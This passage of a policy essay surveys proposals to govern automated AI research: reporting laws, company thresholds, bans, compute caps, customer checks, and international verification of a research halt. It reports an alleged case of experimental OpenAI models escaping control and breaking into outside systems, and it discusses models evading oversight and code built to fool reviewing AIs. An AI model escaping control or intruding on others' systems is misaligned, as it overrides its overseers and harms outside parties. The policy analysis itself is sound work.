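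Deterrence also transfers poorly to AI. Chan and colleagues note that nuclear scholars have long disputed whether the spread of nuclear weapons has made war less likely, and suggest that the spread of dangerous AI capabilities could similarly be stable if using them would be catastrophic. But deterrence requires an identifiable opponent who fears retaliation, so it would not restrain an anonymous criminal or prevent an accident inside a company that did not understand its own systems.

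The attacks on Iran's enrichment plants are a worrying precedent for the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A government that believed a rival was close to runaway progress in AI might attack on much weaker evidence than Israel and the United States had in 2025, because no inspector could tell it how close the rival was.

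## Proposals that apply these controls to AI research automation

Politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed AI versions of almost every control described so far. By early December 2026, legislators in the United States and the European Union had enacted only the mildest kind, rules that make companies assess and report their risks, while the caps, bans and treaties were still proposals.

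### Reporting and inspection

Reporting rules resemble bank supervision more than export licensing, because a company can continue its work as long as it keeps officials informed.

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", so it can cover systems deployed only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) interprets the act's exemption for scientific research narrowly, as covering a model built only to study AI safety, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development. The EU's code of practice asks the companies that sign it to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, but a company owes regulators a detailed report only when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

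California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, address internal use directly. They require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send officials a confidential summary every quarter. New York also requires developers to register every two years and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days to report incidents and doesn't require registration, but its law protects whistleblowers, which New York's does not.

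Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws, as they stood in January 2026. First, the laws' scope is unclear, because neither state defines "extensively" and a model can move from experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it. Second, reports can become outdated. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria. Third, officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them.

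The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that officials would first have to know whom to ask, and nothing would alert them to a purely internal system. This is less of a problem while only a handful of well-known companies are at the frontier, because officials know whom to ask, though they may not know which models to ask about.

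Officials learn about failures from incident reports only after the failures happen. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its tests that summer. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta, experimental models escaped the company's control and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

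*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would close some of these gaps. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan borrows from the reports that American companies file for investors. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person had checked.

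ARI would also define meaningful human oversight to require that people can step in before the company uses an AI system's work, and that the work does not arrive too fast for them to judge. A standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each developer. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or internal use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Developers would not face penalties just for truthful disclosures.

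Of the proposals, this one is the most like bank supervision, and it would share some of that system's weaknesses. Banks have moved assets off their books at the end of a quarter, and an AI company could similarly schedule or label its autonomous work to look better in a filing. Resident examiners and four-day notices would make that harder.

ARI expects that the government may eventually need private inspectors to help with the workload. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, cites credit rating agencies as a warning, because they gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. ARI would address this conflict of interest by passing inspectors' fees through a government fund, limiting how much any inspector can earn from one developer, and having the government assign some inspectors.

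A narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, track AI self-improvement. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Thresholds that companies set or help to set

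AI companies' own rules also require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company was revising in August 2026, has two levels. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had suitable safeguards. The test in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is whether AI could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

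These thresholds are hard to compare. If AI doubled the pace of research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic would reach its threshold while OpenAI would be far from its own, a fivefold speed-up. Each company also measures its own progress, much as large banks estimated their own risks under the Basel rules. ARI adds that developers can revise their safety commitments at any time.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main requirements of the state laws nationally and then override state rules on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within NIST, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would also develop ways to measure AI self-improvement. Approved assessors would periodically check companies' internal deployments and their progress towards AI self-improvement.

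In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Khan (2026) argues that much of this depends on measurements nobody has yet devised. Because CAISI would develop them with the companies and use data the companies supply, the companies could shape the definition of danger. Khan also fears that Congress might override state laws before the federal system works.

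CAISI could recommend safeguards after its evaluation but could not block a release, so the evaluation would not be a licence. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, which would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

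### Does a coding agent count as self-improvement?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to speed up the pipeline that prepares data and trains new models. The agent rewrites some code, the engineer approves the changes, and the next model takes nine days to train instead of ten. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition.

*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. The agent does not meet this definition because an engineer guided it. OpenAI's experiments might not meet it either, since an employee said AI systems largely automate the training of experimental models but run experiments that humans direct. According to Focal News, California's bill uses self-improvement to mean AI systems building more capable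 successors. This definition could include the agent, although it did only a small part of the work.

Scientists from China and Western countries who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day may understand few of them. ARI's test is whether people have enough time and information to judge the work. This is a better test of control, though officials would find it harder to apply than an approval requirement.

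A Chinese proposal replaces the single line with five levels. In Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), the restrictions increase with the AI system's role in research.

| Level | What the AI system does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limited resources and permissions, and outside tests |
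| 4 | Does most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole self-improvement loop | No unsupervised development; international assessment of all experiments |

The agent in the example is at level 1. It would reach level 2 if it tried hundreds of changes by itself and kept the fastest, and level 3 if it invented a new training method. The proposal would also prevent any one system from proposing a change, carrying it out and judging the result. Companies could still dispute the levels, but confusing levels 1 and 2 would only affect whether they had to run the agent in isolation and keep logs.

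The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has started a project to find workable thresholds and acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true self-improvement and asks which "configurations" need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense because the same agent is less worrying when it can only suggest code than when it can start training runs and change its own permissions. An inspector could also check permissions more easily than intentions.

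Lorica doubts that a ban would be clear without an enforceable definition. He distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from a system that improves the process behind later improvements. That distinction is hard to apply to the training pipeline, because saving a day is a limited improvement, but the pipeline is also part of the process that produces the next model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. The agent changed tools that people use to train another model, rather than changing itself.

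These objections count most against a criminal ban, because employees need to know what would send them to prison. They count less against reporting rules, which can cover borderline work without stopping it.

### Bans and caps

*'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the proposal that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave to CNBC. The proposal would make AI self-improvement illegal until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves it. The ban would also cover models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

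As of the end of September, Khanna had announced the bill but not introduced it. Even if he introduces it in December, it will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a broader bill on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules, MeriTalk reports.

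*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute on 28 September, makes a non-binding call for governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, was responding to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. It also asked governments to fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

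A national ban would face the problem of foreign availability. Khanna's bill tries to address it by asking the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use export controls against China.

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. They would also have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, which independent evaluators would verify. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December with Bonta's support. He said it would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, but did not name them.

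The state's emergency services office would review the limits every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could also require that a minimum share go to reducing risk, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

Capping the share of a company's chips that can be used for self-improvement is similar to a leverage limit, and it avoids the need to decide whether an activity is safe or forbidden. But the total can still grow. Under a 20% cap, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, or 200,000 if it doubled its chips. A bank that wants to hold more assets under a leverage limit needs more capital, which can absorb losses. Buying more AI chips provides no such protection, so the state would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute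 limit. Companies would also have a reason to label borderline experiments as product work or safety research.

The waiting period addresses internal deployment more directly. Lorica is sceptical of similar proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems. He finds it more practical to test internal models before they help develop their successors, although someone would still have to decide which models pass. Even a delay that revealed nothing would have the benefit of limiting researchers to older and probably weaker models.

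California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) mentions one measure that would place state evaluators inside large AI companies and another that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. A company could respond to a state law by moving its research elsewhere, as people in Chicago went to the suburbs to buy spray paint, though moving a laboratory is much harder.

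### Customer checks on computing power

Know-your-customer proposals would require cloud companies to check their customers, as careful DNA suppliers do. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records and report them to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

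Such checks could detect a front company renting thousands of chips for a blacklisted developer. They would do little about automation inside a leading AI company, because its suppliers already know who it is and it may own many of its chips. A customer could also split its work among several suppliers so that none saw the total, as Archegos did with its bets. Some important research also needs too few chips to attract attention. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to a study by Peter Barnett cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

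### An IAEA or a non-proliferation treaty for AI

International proposals are meant to stop companies and countries from escaping national rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Access to chips would give countries a reason to join, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers countries help in exchange for restraint.

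The bargain would appeal least to countries that can make their own chips. China's chips are still inferior, so access to better ones might attract it, but the offer would lose value as Chinese factories improved. Members would also have to trust the United States and its allies to keep supplying chips, and American export controls have given China reason to doubt that.

In September 2026, according to Brakel, world leaders called for an international governance institution, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site safety inspectors. An inspector inside a company could see internal deployment, which border controls miss. But inspectors could still miss work at undeclared sites, as happened in Iraq, where the IAEA had access to declared sites while the secret nuclear programme was elsewhere.

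### How governments might verify a halt to research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this problem. The institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher starts from a draft treaty that would both control chips and restrict research. If governments controlled only chips, better algorithms would keep making AI more capable.

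He does not specify exactly which research to ban. Likely candidates are work that advances the most capable general-purpose systems, methods that would make cheating easier, such as training one model across many scattered data centres, and possibly the design of better AI chips. Researchers could continue related work under monitoring, and companies could keep offering their existing models to customers.

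Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Three are meant to limit the spread of models and know-how, and the other 25 apply to secret projects, declared companies or monitored chips.

| Where inspectors would look | Main mechanisms | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, short-notice inspections | Projects that someone reports or that leave records, hire known experts or rent chips | A small project with few people and its own chips |
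| Declared companies | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of experiments | Banned work in the company's code, plans and logs | Work done elsewhere, or code written to fool the reviewing AI |
| Monitored chips | Review of training code, and software that checks what people ask AI models to do | New training methods, or AI systems planning banned experiments | Disguised work and anything on hidden chips |

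Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and rewarding whistleblowers as America's financial regulator does, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. For declared companies he prefers automated review, which could alert inspectors to a banned method in a program without revealing the company's other secrets.

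Another of his preferred mechanisms is for inspectors to review all training in large data centres. A group might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale, and the group would need a large data centre to get the full benefit. Inspectors could then notice the undeclared method. This would fail only if the group also had a large data centre that inspectors had not found.

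Automation makes verification easier because monitoring an AI system's work raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring a scientist's. It also makes verification harder, because a secret project that uses AI systems as researchers needs fewer people and so has fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people now have the skills to matter for frontier research. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so secret data centres concern him most.

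He would therefore also try to stop such models from being built or spreading. One option is to cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. These limits would probably rule out many ordinary programming tools too. Evaluators also cannot yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability.

Scher uses older laws mainly to show that governments have accepted similar powers before. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, although none has ever done so.

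The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapon designs is a precedent for reviewing research before publication and for keeping algorithms from spreading. It is a weak precedent for detection, because a secrecy law does not help officials find out who has made a discovery. In the *Progressive* case, the government learned of the article before publication and still failed to keep the information secret. Algorithms may be even harder to contain. Scher notes that they are often small pieces of knowledge, and a researcher can remember one when changing jobs. The need for fissile material was also a second barrier to building a nuclear weapon, whereas someone who learns a better algorithm may already have the chips to use it.

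Multilateral export controls could be used to keep capable models from spreading. Scher calls the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on intrusion software the closest precedent for applying such controls to a category of software. That entry caused trouble for security researchers, so a similar control on models that can do AI research would need exemptions for safety testing from the start. It also would not cover internal deployment, because it would apply only to exports.
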